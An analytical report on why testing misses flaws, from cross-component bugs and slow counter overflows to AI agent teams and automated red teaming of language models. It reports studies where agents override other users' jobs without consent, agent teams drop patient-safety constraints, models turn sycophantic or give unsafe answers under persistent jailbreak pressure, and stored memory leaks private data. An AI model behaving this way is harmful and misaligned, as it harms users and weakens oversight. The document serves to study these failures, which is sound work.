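If the missing goal is the main obstacle, telling the tester what to protect should remove much of the difficulty. Some evidence fits this. Supplying the broken rule nearly doubled code review's score on Anthropic's logic errors, and the software's name seems to have given AnonVul's agents similar help. But none of AnonVul's experiments told the agents which rule the application broke, so there is no direct measurement of this effect for business rules.

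For access rights, the method of search seems to matter more than the goal. Duarte and colleagues tested the parts of ABSENTIA separately and found that the system caught extra flaws because it sent an agent to every route. Having the agent spell out each route's rules cut the number of reports by a third without losing any of those flaws. This makes sense if the agents could already guess the basic rule, that users may reach only their own data, and mainly needed to check it on every route.

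For the token-deletion flaw, giving the model a specific goal was not enough. The researchers asked it to look for authorisation flaws, but it failed because it accepted a check that didn't work. FLINT's separate verification program solved that problem, which a clearer instruction might not have done.

A stated rule can hide a design flaw. If a shop's owners tell a tester that each account may use one coupon, the tester can confirm that the program enforces this and report nothing wrong. To find the flaw, the tester needs to know the rule's purpose. A tester that knows the shop wants to give one discount per person has a reason to check whether someone can get a second discount by opening another account.

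## Flaws that arise between components

A program can also fail when every part of it does what its designers asked. In a cross-component flaw, each part meets its own specification and the combination fails. Suppose a photo-sharing site has two services, one that handles logins and one that stores the photos:

| Service | What its specification requires | What its developers assume |
|---|---|---|
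| Login service | Forward requests only from users who have logged in | The storage service checks who owns the photo |
| Storage service | Carry out every request that the login service forwards | The login service has already checked who owns the photo |

Ann can log in and delete Ben's photos, because neither service checks who owns them.

Testing the services one at a time is unlikely to reveal this. To test the storage service alone, a developer usually writes a stand-in for the login service that sends sample requests. A developer who believes that the login service checks ownership will probably make the stand-in send requests only from owners, so the test repeats the mistaken assumption. Even if the stand-in sent Ann's request, deleting the photo would be correct under the storage service's specification. The tester needs to check results against a rule for the whole site, such as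 that users may delete only their own photos.

Testing combinations also takes far more work. An application with 30 services has

30 × 29 / 2 = 435

pairs of services, and some flaws need three or more services to appear.

A chain of separate flaws differs from a flaw that arises between components. An intruder might guess a weak password on a printer, find a server's password stored there, and then exploit an unpatched fault in the server. Each of these is a flaw by itself, so a tester that examines the printer and the server separately can find all three, though it may underestimate the damage they could do together. Fixing any one of them breaks the chain. On the photo site, by contrast, neither service has a fault to fix until someone decides which of them should check ownership.

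### The gap between two fuzzers

Testing part by part can also miss an ordinary bug. Ormandy (2021), a researcher at Google's vulnerability-finding team Project Zero, discovered a memory error in Mozilla's cryptography library NSS and investigated why years of testing had not caught it. The library reserved 2,048 bytes for a digital signature, then copied the signature in without checking that it would fit. The code dates from 2003, and the mistake became exploitable in 2012.

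NSS had received regular scrutiny, unlike DjVuLibre, which was a neglected dependency. It was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz, Mozilla and Google had fuzzed it separately, and a commercial code checker had monitored it since 2008. AddressSanitizer would have detected the error easily if any test had triggered it.

The fuzzers missed the flaw because Mozilla tested each part of NSS separately. One fuzzer generated varied data of the kind that certificates contain, decoded it and threw the result away. It might have produced a dangerous key, but it never used the key to check a signature. Another tested encrypted connections, which involved checking certificates, but it always used the same certificates. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the NSS fuzzers into one figure, so the vulnerable code looked well tested even though none of the fuzzers that ran it could produce an input that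 would trigger the flaw.

Ormandy also blames a 10,000-byte limit on each input, but this was probably less important, since by Ormandy's account a few kilobytes are enough to trigger the error. The more useful recommendations are to pass the decoded data on to the functions that use it, and to report coverage separately for each fuzzer. The fuzzer that found the bug used two experimental techniques, but Ormandy gives them little credit and thinks even basic fuzzing could have found the bug earlier.

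The danger to users depended on which program called the library. According to a Mozilla security advisory (2021), the flaw did not affect Firefox but did affect other programs that use NSS to verify signatures, such as the email program Thunderbird and the office suite LibreOffice. A test of NSS alone could have found the memory error, but not which programs it put at risk.

### Permission checks spread over several services

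Many large web applications consist of small services that different teams may write in different programming languages. *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes NEO, a tester built to find missing permission checks in such applications.

One flaw it found, in the shopping application Mall4cloud, closely resembles the photo example. A user's request to change roles passes through several services. The services confirm who the user is and that the user may switch roles. But none of them checks which role the user asked for, so an ordinary user could become an administrator.

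NEO uses a language model to identify operations that need protection, such as changing a role. A conventional analysis program then traces how a user's request could reach each operation, even when the path crosses several services. Finally, the model looks for permission checks along the path and judges whether they are adequate. Li and colleagues compared NEO with other testers on 44 flaws in 25 open-source applications:

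| Tester | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| NEO | 39 | 12 |
| EnIGMA, an AI agent that searches and reads files | 15 | 14 |
| CodeQL, run on each service separately | 7 | 6 |

Of NEO's 39 flaws, 24 were new. The code EnIGMA was reading often exceeded its context window. In one application, a single path ran through more than 35 functions in different services.

The score of 39 out of 44 is inflated, because the 44 include only flaws that were already public or that one of the testers found. NEO found 15 of the 18 published flaws, which is a fairer measure. Neither figure is a detection rate for cross-component flaws, because some of the flaws lie within one service. In the shop Newbee Mall, for example, a payment function let any user mark any order as paid because it never checked who owned the order.

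To find these flaws, a tester has to know which operations need protection as well as how to follow a request from one service to the next. MScan, an older analysis program for Java, can follow data between services, and it found 8 flaws on its own. With NEO's list of those operations, it found 16, while NEO found 19 in the same applications.

NEO also makes errors at some boundaries between components. Four of its false alarms arose because it failed to find an existing check, for instance in an outside service or a configuration file. It also missed a published flaw in which one part of an application used the exact text of a web address to decide whether a visitor must log in, while another part simplified the address before acting on it. Either rule is reasonable alone, but together they let a visitor skip the login. MScan found this flaw because it accounted for the simplification.

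The same kind of mismatch can occur in serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) describes how developers set permissions separately for each function, while the cloud provider controls access centrally.

### Attacks that take many steps

Penetration testing means attacking a network with its owner's permission to see how far an intruder could get. It mostly involves chaining separate flaws, but it requires a similar ability, because the tester has to use what it learns in one part of the network to get into another.

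AI agents have often been bad at finding flaws that arise between components. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five AI systems. They attributed 42% of the failures to a missing capability and 58% to bad planning or losing track of earlier results.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
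| Missing tool or wrongly written command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing too early to one path | 16% |
| Gathering information without ever acting on it | 12% |
| Completing separate stages but failing to connect them | 12% |

An agent that forgets earlier findings may discover a password while exploring the network but no longer have it when it needs to log in. An agent that commits to one approach too early may ignore an easier route. On one practice machine, the system PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and tried 47 times to crack them, but never tried to get in without cracking them.

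The causes of failure depended heavily on the length of the attack. In web exercises that typically took one to three steps, 68% of the failures came from missing capabilities. On a practice network of five computers, where a successful attack took five to ten steps, 79% came from problems with planning and memory. A good score on short exercises is therefore weak evidence that an agent can test a whole network.

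The researchers then built PentestGPT v2, which estimates how hard each path is and keeps its findings in a separate record. It took over four of the five computers, while the older systems took over two at most. With better tools alone, it still took over two. Adding the difficulty estimates raised the count to three, and adding the record raised it to four. This supports their diagnosis, although each of these two additions gained only one computer, on a single network.

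PentestGPT v2 failed on one of 13 other practice machines. That machine used a communication protocol with no public documentation. After three unsuccessful attempts, PentestGPT v2 rated the path as too hard and abandoned it. Its new design required this, so the failure looks like a systematic miss.

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give some reason to doubt Deng and colleagues' argument that better models alone will not eliminate planning failures. On AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, models with the same budget completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview later completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts.

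But the software around the model still matters. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test of 18 models on a live corporate network, in which only Claude Mythos finished the attack. When the consulting firm Booz Allen gave the 15th-ranked model better attack software, it matched the leader. Better models and better supporting software both seem to help agents complete long attacks, but an agent that completes one route through a network may still miss others.

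### AI agents and professionals on the same network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI systems test a university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, uses a supervising agent to direct other agents. It came second overall, and 9 of its 11 submitted findings were valid.

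ARTEMIS worked on several targets at once but tended to report a flaw and move on. The best professionals were more likely to use a first success to get further into the network. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a minor fault in a remote-control device and missed a critical flaw that gave control of a Windows machine. Eight of the ten professionals found the critical flaw.

Moving on too quickly was one cause, and another was that the attack required a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS used poorly. Its reliance on text commands helped elsewhere, allowing it to break into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load the server's web page.

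The researchers also gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them in at least one trial. This suggests that its main difficulty was recognising what to pursue rather than carrying out the attack. Professionals also lost track of leads. One noted a vulnerable server, which others reported, but never returned to it.

The comparison is too small to establish how agents and professionals differ in general. ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the result is weak evidence of how current agents would compare. The professionals had up to ten hours each, although most real penetration tests last one to two weeks. A longer test might have favoured people who were still working their way deeper into the network.

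### Teams in which nobody tests the whole product

As with flaws between components, a group of AI agents can produce a harmful result even when each agent behaves acceptably alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. Agents working on narrow parts of a problem tended to drop constraints that applied to the whole.

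Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one experiment, they asked for a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least

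(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. In some runs a single agent built the program, and in others a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in a second experiment, on recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. No one could have predicted these results from testing one agent, or from testing a team of the same model on a different task.

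The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. An agent that saw a problem outside its assigned part often left it alone. Mozilla's fuzzers had left a similar gap in NSS.

On the sepsis task, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams across all the models. Once the researchers accounted for whether agents tested, noticed harm and attempted a fix, the gap shrank to about 4 points. This is good evidence, but not proof, that neglecting the whole program was a major cause of the gap. An AI model labelled the agents' behaviour after seeing how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels. The explanation also worked less well for the news task.

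Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider safety. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the whole program's safety and authority to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written safety specification. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

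### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal, but agents that work for different people may compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with groups in which each person had their own agent. The 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

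When agents running on Claude Opus 5 shared a computing budget and could send each other messages, they achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent serving everybody achieved 64%. Some failures required a group:

- **Stalling:** As groups sharing the budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.
- **Overriding others:** GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did.
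- **Acting before reading messages:** In group orders and bookings, one user had a special request, and it nearly always went out before an agent completed the order. But that agent had the message in view only 47% to 67% of the time.

A test of one agent can't reveal these failures, because they involve waiting for other agents, cancelling their jobs or missing their messages. Other failures in the study may not depend on a group. For example, a single agent can also make unsupported claims about people.

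The researchers also reran group orders and bookings in which Opus 5 agents had ignored the special request, to separate bad luck from a repeatable problem. With no changes, 45.5% of the reruns succeeded. This rose to 73.1% when the system required agents to read their messages before completing an order. Many of the original failures were therefore bad luck, but unread messages probably caused a large share of the rest.

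A group can do worse than a single agent for reasons other than poor coordination. In the clinic, Opus 5 groups met the goal for 70.5% of urgent patients, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Detailed instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the groups' score to 95.3%. Much of the original gap may have come from how each agent handled its own patient.

Agents can also cause trouble for each other without exchanging messages. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads after receiving a tip about which to take. Adding a warning that others might follow the tip made most agents crowd onto the other road. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. A tester that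 gave the warning to one agent would see nothing wrong with its choice, because avoiding a road that others may choose is sensible for one driver.

Testing groups of agents takes a lot of computation. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with groups of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The stalling grew worse as groups got larger, so testers who use small groups to save computation may miss it. Finding no stalling among four agents is weak evidence that sixteen won't stall.

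## Failures that build up over time

A test can also be too short. In a slow-burn failure, no single step looks wrong, but the harm accumulates. Suppose a web service answers every request correctly but fails to release 100 bytes of memory each time. At 50 requests a second, it loses 432 MB a day, and a computer with 16 GB of memory runs out after about 37 days.

Unlike a race, this failure does not depend on the order of the requests. SQLite's WAL-reset bug stayed hidden for more than 15 years, but it was a race, and one badly timed collision was enough to lose data.

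A failure that builds up over time also differs from one that is merely rare. If one request in a billion crashes the service, a thousand one-hour tests are as likely to find the fault as a single thousand-hour test. The memory loss takes about 890 hours to do damage, so the thousand-hour test will expose it, but the one-hour tests will all miss it because each starts with fresh memory.

### Why testers start afresh

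Many fuzzers reset the target between inputs, so that one saved input is enough to reproduce a crash. *InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026) reports that every fuzzing engine OSS-Fuzz supports treats each input in isolation. This suits an image decoder, but not a network program whose response to one message depends on the messages before it.

One specialized fuzzer records the messages that simulated devices exchange, replays some of them to bring the program to a chosen point, and then sends an altered message. It found seven previously unknown crashes in OpenThread, software that connects small wireless devices, and the maintainers have fixed them. A much simpler method, which packs a series of messages into one input for the ordinary fuzzer AFL++, found the same seven, though it found some of them in fewer of its runs. For these crashes, a suitable harness seems to have mattered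 more than a specialized fuzzer.

*Is Stateful Fuzzing Really Challenging?* (2024) warns that a fuzzer that replays a fixed opening and then alters only one message misses faults that depend on how several messages relate. Replay also becomes slow when a fault appears only after a long series of inputs. The leaking web service, for example, handles 160 million requests before it runs out of memory.

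Short tests can find some faults that build up over time. OSS-Fuzz reports many memory leaks, because a leak checker needs only one short run to detect memory that the program has lost track of. The checker can't detect a list that the program still uses but never shortens, since the program hasn't lost track of that memory.

AI agents usually stop at a limit on time or cost. AnonVul's rerun with a larger budget produced few extra successes, but we learn little from it about failures that build up over time, because flaws in access rights rarely develop that way. Tests of AI models are often shorter still. Many end after one exchange, and Salmani and Lewis (2026) say in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that multi-turn tests usually last three to ten turns.

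### A counter that overflows after 248 days

In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power on their Boeing 787s at least every 120 days. A software counter inside each generator control unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which sent the unit into a failsafe mode (Federal Register, 2015). If the aircraft's four main units had all started at the same time, they would fail together, even in flight, and the aircraft would lose its alternating current. Having four generators would not prevent this, because it protects against separate breakdowns rather than simultaneous ones.

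The order doesn't give the counter's size or speed, but 248 days fits a signed 32-bit counter that ticks 100 times a second. Such a counter can go no higher than 2,147,483,647, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so it overflows after

2³¹ / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days

A 20-minute test that starts the counter from zero reaches 120,000, less than 0.006% of the limit. About 17,900 of these tests would add up to 248.6 days of running time but still miss the overflow, because each one starts from zero. A tester could reach the overflow in seconds by setting the counter just below its limit before starting.

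Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing, though the order doesn't explain how. In *Overflow triggering AC power cut-off in Boeing 787*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Mentré (2015) wrote that the fault had never occurred on a real aircraft and that automatic overflow checks would have prevented it. The FAA's later *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) requires new software instead of the regular power-off.

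A similar fault in macOS was found only after it reached users. In *We Found a Ticking Time Bomb in macOS TCP Networking*, Ryan and Evan describe a fleet of Macs that their company, Photon, runs around the clock. On 30 March 2026, several machines stopped opening new network connections 49.7 days after their last restart, which is how long a 32-bit counter of milliseconds takes to overflow. Apple's code allowed the network clock only to move forward, so the clock froze when the counter returned to zero. The system normally discards a closed connection after 30 seconds, but with the clock frozen it kept every one, and the machines gradually ran out of ports, the numbered slots that new connections need.

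Ryan and Evan tested this explanation on two other Macs that were about half an hour from the limit. A script opened and closed connections at a steady rate. Before the overflow, the number of closed connections awaiting disposal levelled off at around 200, but afterwards it only rose. One machine still held 2,852 of them nearly three minutes after the script had stopped, when there should have been almost none.

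The people who reported the macOS networking bug overstated how many users it affects. According to greenmini.host's *macOS Tahoe networking bug after 49 days uptime*, not all Macs have it, and Apple seems to have fixed it in macOS 26.4. Their evidence for the cause is still strong. They ask who would run a test for 50 days, but their own experiment took less than an hour because they used machines that had already been running for 49 days.

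### What reading the code can reveal

Without waiting for a failure, a reviewer can see from the code that a counter has only 32 bits, or that a program adds to a list and never removes anything, but it is harder to notice that this matters. Ryan and Evan think a code review would have passed the macOS fault because the logic looks reasonable, and they already knew about the 49.7-day pattern when they examined the source.

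Software aging is a common form of gradual failure. *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift* (2025) defines it as declining performance or failure after software runs continuously for a long time, as internal errors accumulate and use up the computer's resources. Regular restarts are one remedy, as they were on the 787.

Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, looked for failures that build up over time in programs written by AI. They had AI tools write four small web services, each in three programming languages, and discarded any version that failed its functional tests. The 12 remaining programs then handled a steady load for 48 hours. Memory use rose significantly in 11 of the 12 runs. The fastest rise was about 4.4 MB an hour, or only 1.5 MB in a 20-minute test. At that rate, the program would fill the test computer's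 16 GB of memory in about five months.

The researchers measured memory use across the whole computer, so some of the growth may have come from the operating system. Three comparable but not exactly equivalent Python programs written by people used up memory faster than the AI-written versions, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

The team also reviewed the code, using conventional analysis tools and AI agents. In five of the 12 programs, the review found a fault that matched the symptoms well. The match was partial or conditional in four and weak in three.

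Reading the code clearly worked better than running it for one service, which stored customers' card numbers. Its Python version kept a table that grew with every new pair of phone and card numbers and never shrank. The 48-hour test sent only a limited set of numbers, so the table may hardly have grown, whereas a real business gets new customers all the time. Running the program worked better for a process monitor written in Rust, which slowed down, handled fewer requests and used more memory, although the reviewers found nothing in its code that would keep accumulating.

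None of these researchers tested fuzzers or AI agents on a set of known faults that build up slowly, so their work doesn't give a detection rate. The shortage of long tests doesn't show that testers would miss such faults. An agent that can read the code, find the counter and change its starting value might do quite well.

### The xz backdoor

People can also build up harm on purpose. Many Linux systems include xz, a package for compressing files. In early 2024, two releases of xz contained a backdoor that could have compromised SSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely. bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor* describes a two-year effort in which the attacker wore down the maintainer with fake bug reports and created pressure to let others help run the project. Bug reports and offers of help are ordinary in open-source software, so each step would have been hard to object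 to.

The last step was plainly malicious, but the attacker disguised it. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the harmful code was in files that looked like test data, and that people who examined the public repository would have seen nothing wrong. The downloadable releases contained another piece that was not in the repository.

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024), an engineer at Microsoft, reports discovering the scheme after noticing that logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using a lot of processor time. A login attempt that should have taken 0.299 seconds took 0.807. The server still correctly refused the attempt, so a test that checked only the server's response would have passed.

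Valgrind, an automated tool that checks how programs use memory, produced unexpected errors on 24 February, just after the first bad release and 34 days before Freund's announcement. The errors were a symptom of the attack but looked like an ordinary bug, and the second bad release, on 9 March, included an attempt to work around them. Freund concluded that the person who made these changes was probably part of the attack, so a report of the errors to the project may have gone directly to that person.

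Few Linux distributions had adopted the two releases by then, and most of those that had were using them only in pre-release versions. Luck played a large part in the discovery. An automated tester could compare login times between releases, but only if someone had decided beforehand that a half-second difference counts as a failure. We also can't tell from one exposed attack how many others remain hidden.

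### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, so the failure built up through changes to the model rather than hours of use. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

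Before release, automated evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model. User approval is a poor test for flattery because people tend to enjoy being flattered. In an earlier statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

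The missing oracle explains this failure better than the length of the tests does. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, so longer tests might not have helped much. OpenAI could also see within two days of the full release that something was wrong.

### Safeguards in long conversations

A few months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly direct a person in crisis to a helpline at first, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

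A long conversation is riskier even if the model never gets worse. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply among 51 is

1 − 0.95⁵¹ ≈ 0.93

or 93%. To show that safeguards weaken, researchers have to compare the rate of safe replies at different points in the conversation.

Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests. One asked for medical guidance that should come from a professional, and the other for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a separate AI model judged every reply. For short conversations, they branched the dialogue at every turn and scored all the branches, repeating the process ten times. For long ones, they ran 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request.

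| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 percentage points by the sixth reply and only 18 more over the next 45 replies. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell even faster, from about 9.5 to 5.5 within three turns. A test of half a dozen exchanges would therefore catch much of the weakness that a single question misses.

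Later in the conversations, the judge rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe while the model's replies continued to get worse, so harsher messages probably don't fully explain the decline. The model's earlier unsafe replies stay in the conversation and may encourage further unsafe replies, but the experiment didn't separate this effect from those of length or repetition. It also relied on one automated judge, two requests and a simulated user who never gave up, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

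OpenAI's later results are more encouraging. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by a further 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

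The 2026 update also addresses warning signs that are spread over several conversations and might look harmless individually. ChatGPT can now keep short, temporary notes about serious safety concerns and consult them later. A tester that starts every conversation with a blank history can't check whether this works.

### Memory that outlasts a conversation

Stored notes can cause harm as well as prevent it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice that has saved notes about one patient's diabetes. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. Nobody attacked it, and each note was reasonable when the assistant saved it.

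Counting violations over time does not prove that memory caused them. When the researchers ran an assistant on old emails from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated with or without memory, and the emails themselves became more sensitive over the same period. The researchers therefore saved copies of an assistant's memory at regular intervals and tested the assistant on the same 40 requests with each copy. They attributed a violation to memory only if an assistant without memory had handled the same request safely and the unsafe content could have come from the stored notes.

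Violations generally increased as memory grew. In the invented medical and university records, memory systems that searched widely through old notes reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent notes mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the order of past events changed some of the results but not the general trend, which is what we would expect if the harm comes from accumulation. The rates apply only to the requests tested, some of which the researchers chose because they had caused violations in a pilot run.

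Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that operate a computer, using 20 routine programming tasks. They filled the agents' memories with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords and similar secrets more often as the notes grew longer. With only 20 tasks, the size of each increase is uncertain. The method is useful because a tester can fill the memory in advance instead of waiting months for it to fill.

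Even a few stored preferences can affect an agent's later actions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, then set them professional tasks where those traits should not have mattered. The models chose worse settings for their tools at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. The researchers had refined the 105 scenarios to bring out the problem, so everyday rates are probably lower.

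Some evidence comes from real users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) collected two weeks of interactions from 38 people. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile of the user raised its tendency to agree too readily by 45%. Two weeks is longer than most tests but short compared with how long people use an assistant.

The evidence is thinnest for gradual change over months of real use. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that memory can make a temporary failure last, but acknowledges that the research doesn't establish how common this is in deployed systems. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that drift from their intended behaviour over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. Its estimate that the change becomes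 significant after about 1,000 interactions comes from simulations, and the survey treats it as a rough order of magnitude. A tester might still detect the drift by giving the agent the same tasks at the beginning and again after 1,000 interactions.

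## What automated red teaming of AI models leaves out

An automated red team could attack an AI model for months and still miss serious failures, although longer tests can catch some that build up over time. The red team may keep repeating attacks that already work, and it looks only for harms that someone has listed. The model may also detect the test and behave better than it otherwise would.

Even so, automated attackers have often found more failures than people have.

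### Automated attackers and people compared

A language model can answer the same prompt safely nine times and unsafely the tenth, so testers have to try each prompt repeatedly. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says automated tools make this work less time-consuming. AI agents can now also choose and run the attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one person used an agent from the security company Dreadnode to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in roughly three hours.

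Dreadnode also runs Crucible, a website where people try to get past the safeguards of AI models, for example by making a model reveal a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of its challenges. Users eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they took on when they automated at least part of the work, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

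"Automated" here means that a person wrote a script, so the study compares people with and without a tool. The amount of effort also differed greatly, with automated sessions averaging 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0. Someone who quits after five prompts counts as a manual failure, while someone who writes a program has already shown unusual persistence and probably some skill. But people tended to automate the harder challenges, which would lower automation's score. The gap of 22 percentage points is therefore a poor estimate of what automation adds by itself.

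People without automation did better on five of the 30 challenges, but hardly anyone had automated those. The 0% automated success rate on one of them was based on about two users. According to the researchers' breakdown, two other challenges were never solved by hand. An automated session solved one of these on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up.

The study also reports that people were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 for automated ones. This probably reflects which challenges people chose to automate, since they have little reason to write a program for something they can solve by hand in two minutes. The paper's speed figures are inconsistent. It describes manual solutions as 5.2 times faster, though those medians imply nearly eight times, and it lists a manual solving time for one of the challenges that nobody solved by hand.

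Wei and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving their automated search and the human experts the same budget. The search found 47 problems and the experts found 12. The experts missed at least 35 of the 47, and the researchers rated 21 of the 47 as high severity. The totals don't show how many of the experts' 12 the search missed, and the test covered only one model.

NIST, the US standards agency, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents running on 13 models. The organisers did not compare the participants with an automated attacker, so the results don't show whether a program would have done better.

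### Attacks that become more alike

Many automated red teams train the attacking model by reinforcement learning. The model writes attacks, earns a reward when one succeeds, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues explain in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this leads the attacker to repeat nearly the same successful attack. A model without this training avoids the repetition when asked for varied attacks, but its attacks rarely work.

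Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI wanted attacks that were both varied and effective. They had a language model write a long list of specific goals, each with its own test for success, and trained the attacker to pursue them. The attacks were now diverse by the usual measures, but the attacker often relied on a small set of tactics. The researchers therefore showed it its past attempts and rewarded it for succeeding in a different style. They report considerably more varied attacks than earlier general methods produced.

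Attackers without such a reward still narrow their range of attacks. In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported this loss of variety when an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other. In November, Tava (2026) reproduced the effect in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*.

Tava's attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a separate AI model judged whether each attack worked. A success earned 1 point and a failure 0. The training procedure then compared each attack with the other attacks on the same request. If 4 of the 16 succeeded, the average was 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success received a score of

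(1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7

and each failure a score of about −0.6. The attacker became more likely to repeat whatever had a positive score. An original attack and a near copy of an old one both received 1.7, so the attacker had no reason to look for a new weakness once it could exploit an old one reliably.

In each round, the attacker went through this process twice, and then the defender trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava ran 12 rounds and repeated the whole experiment three times.

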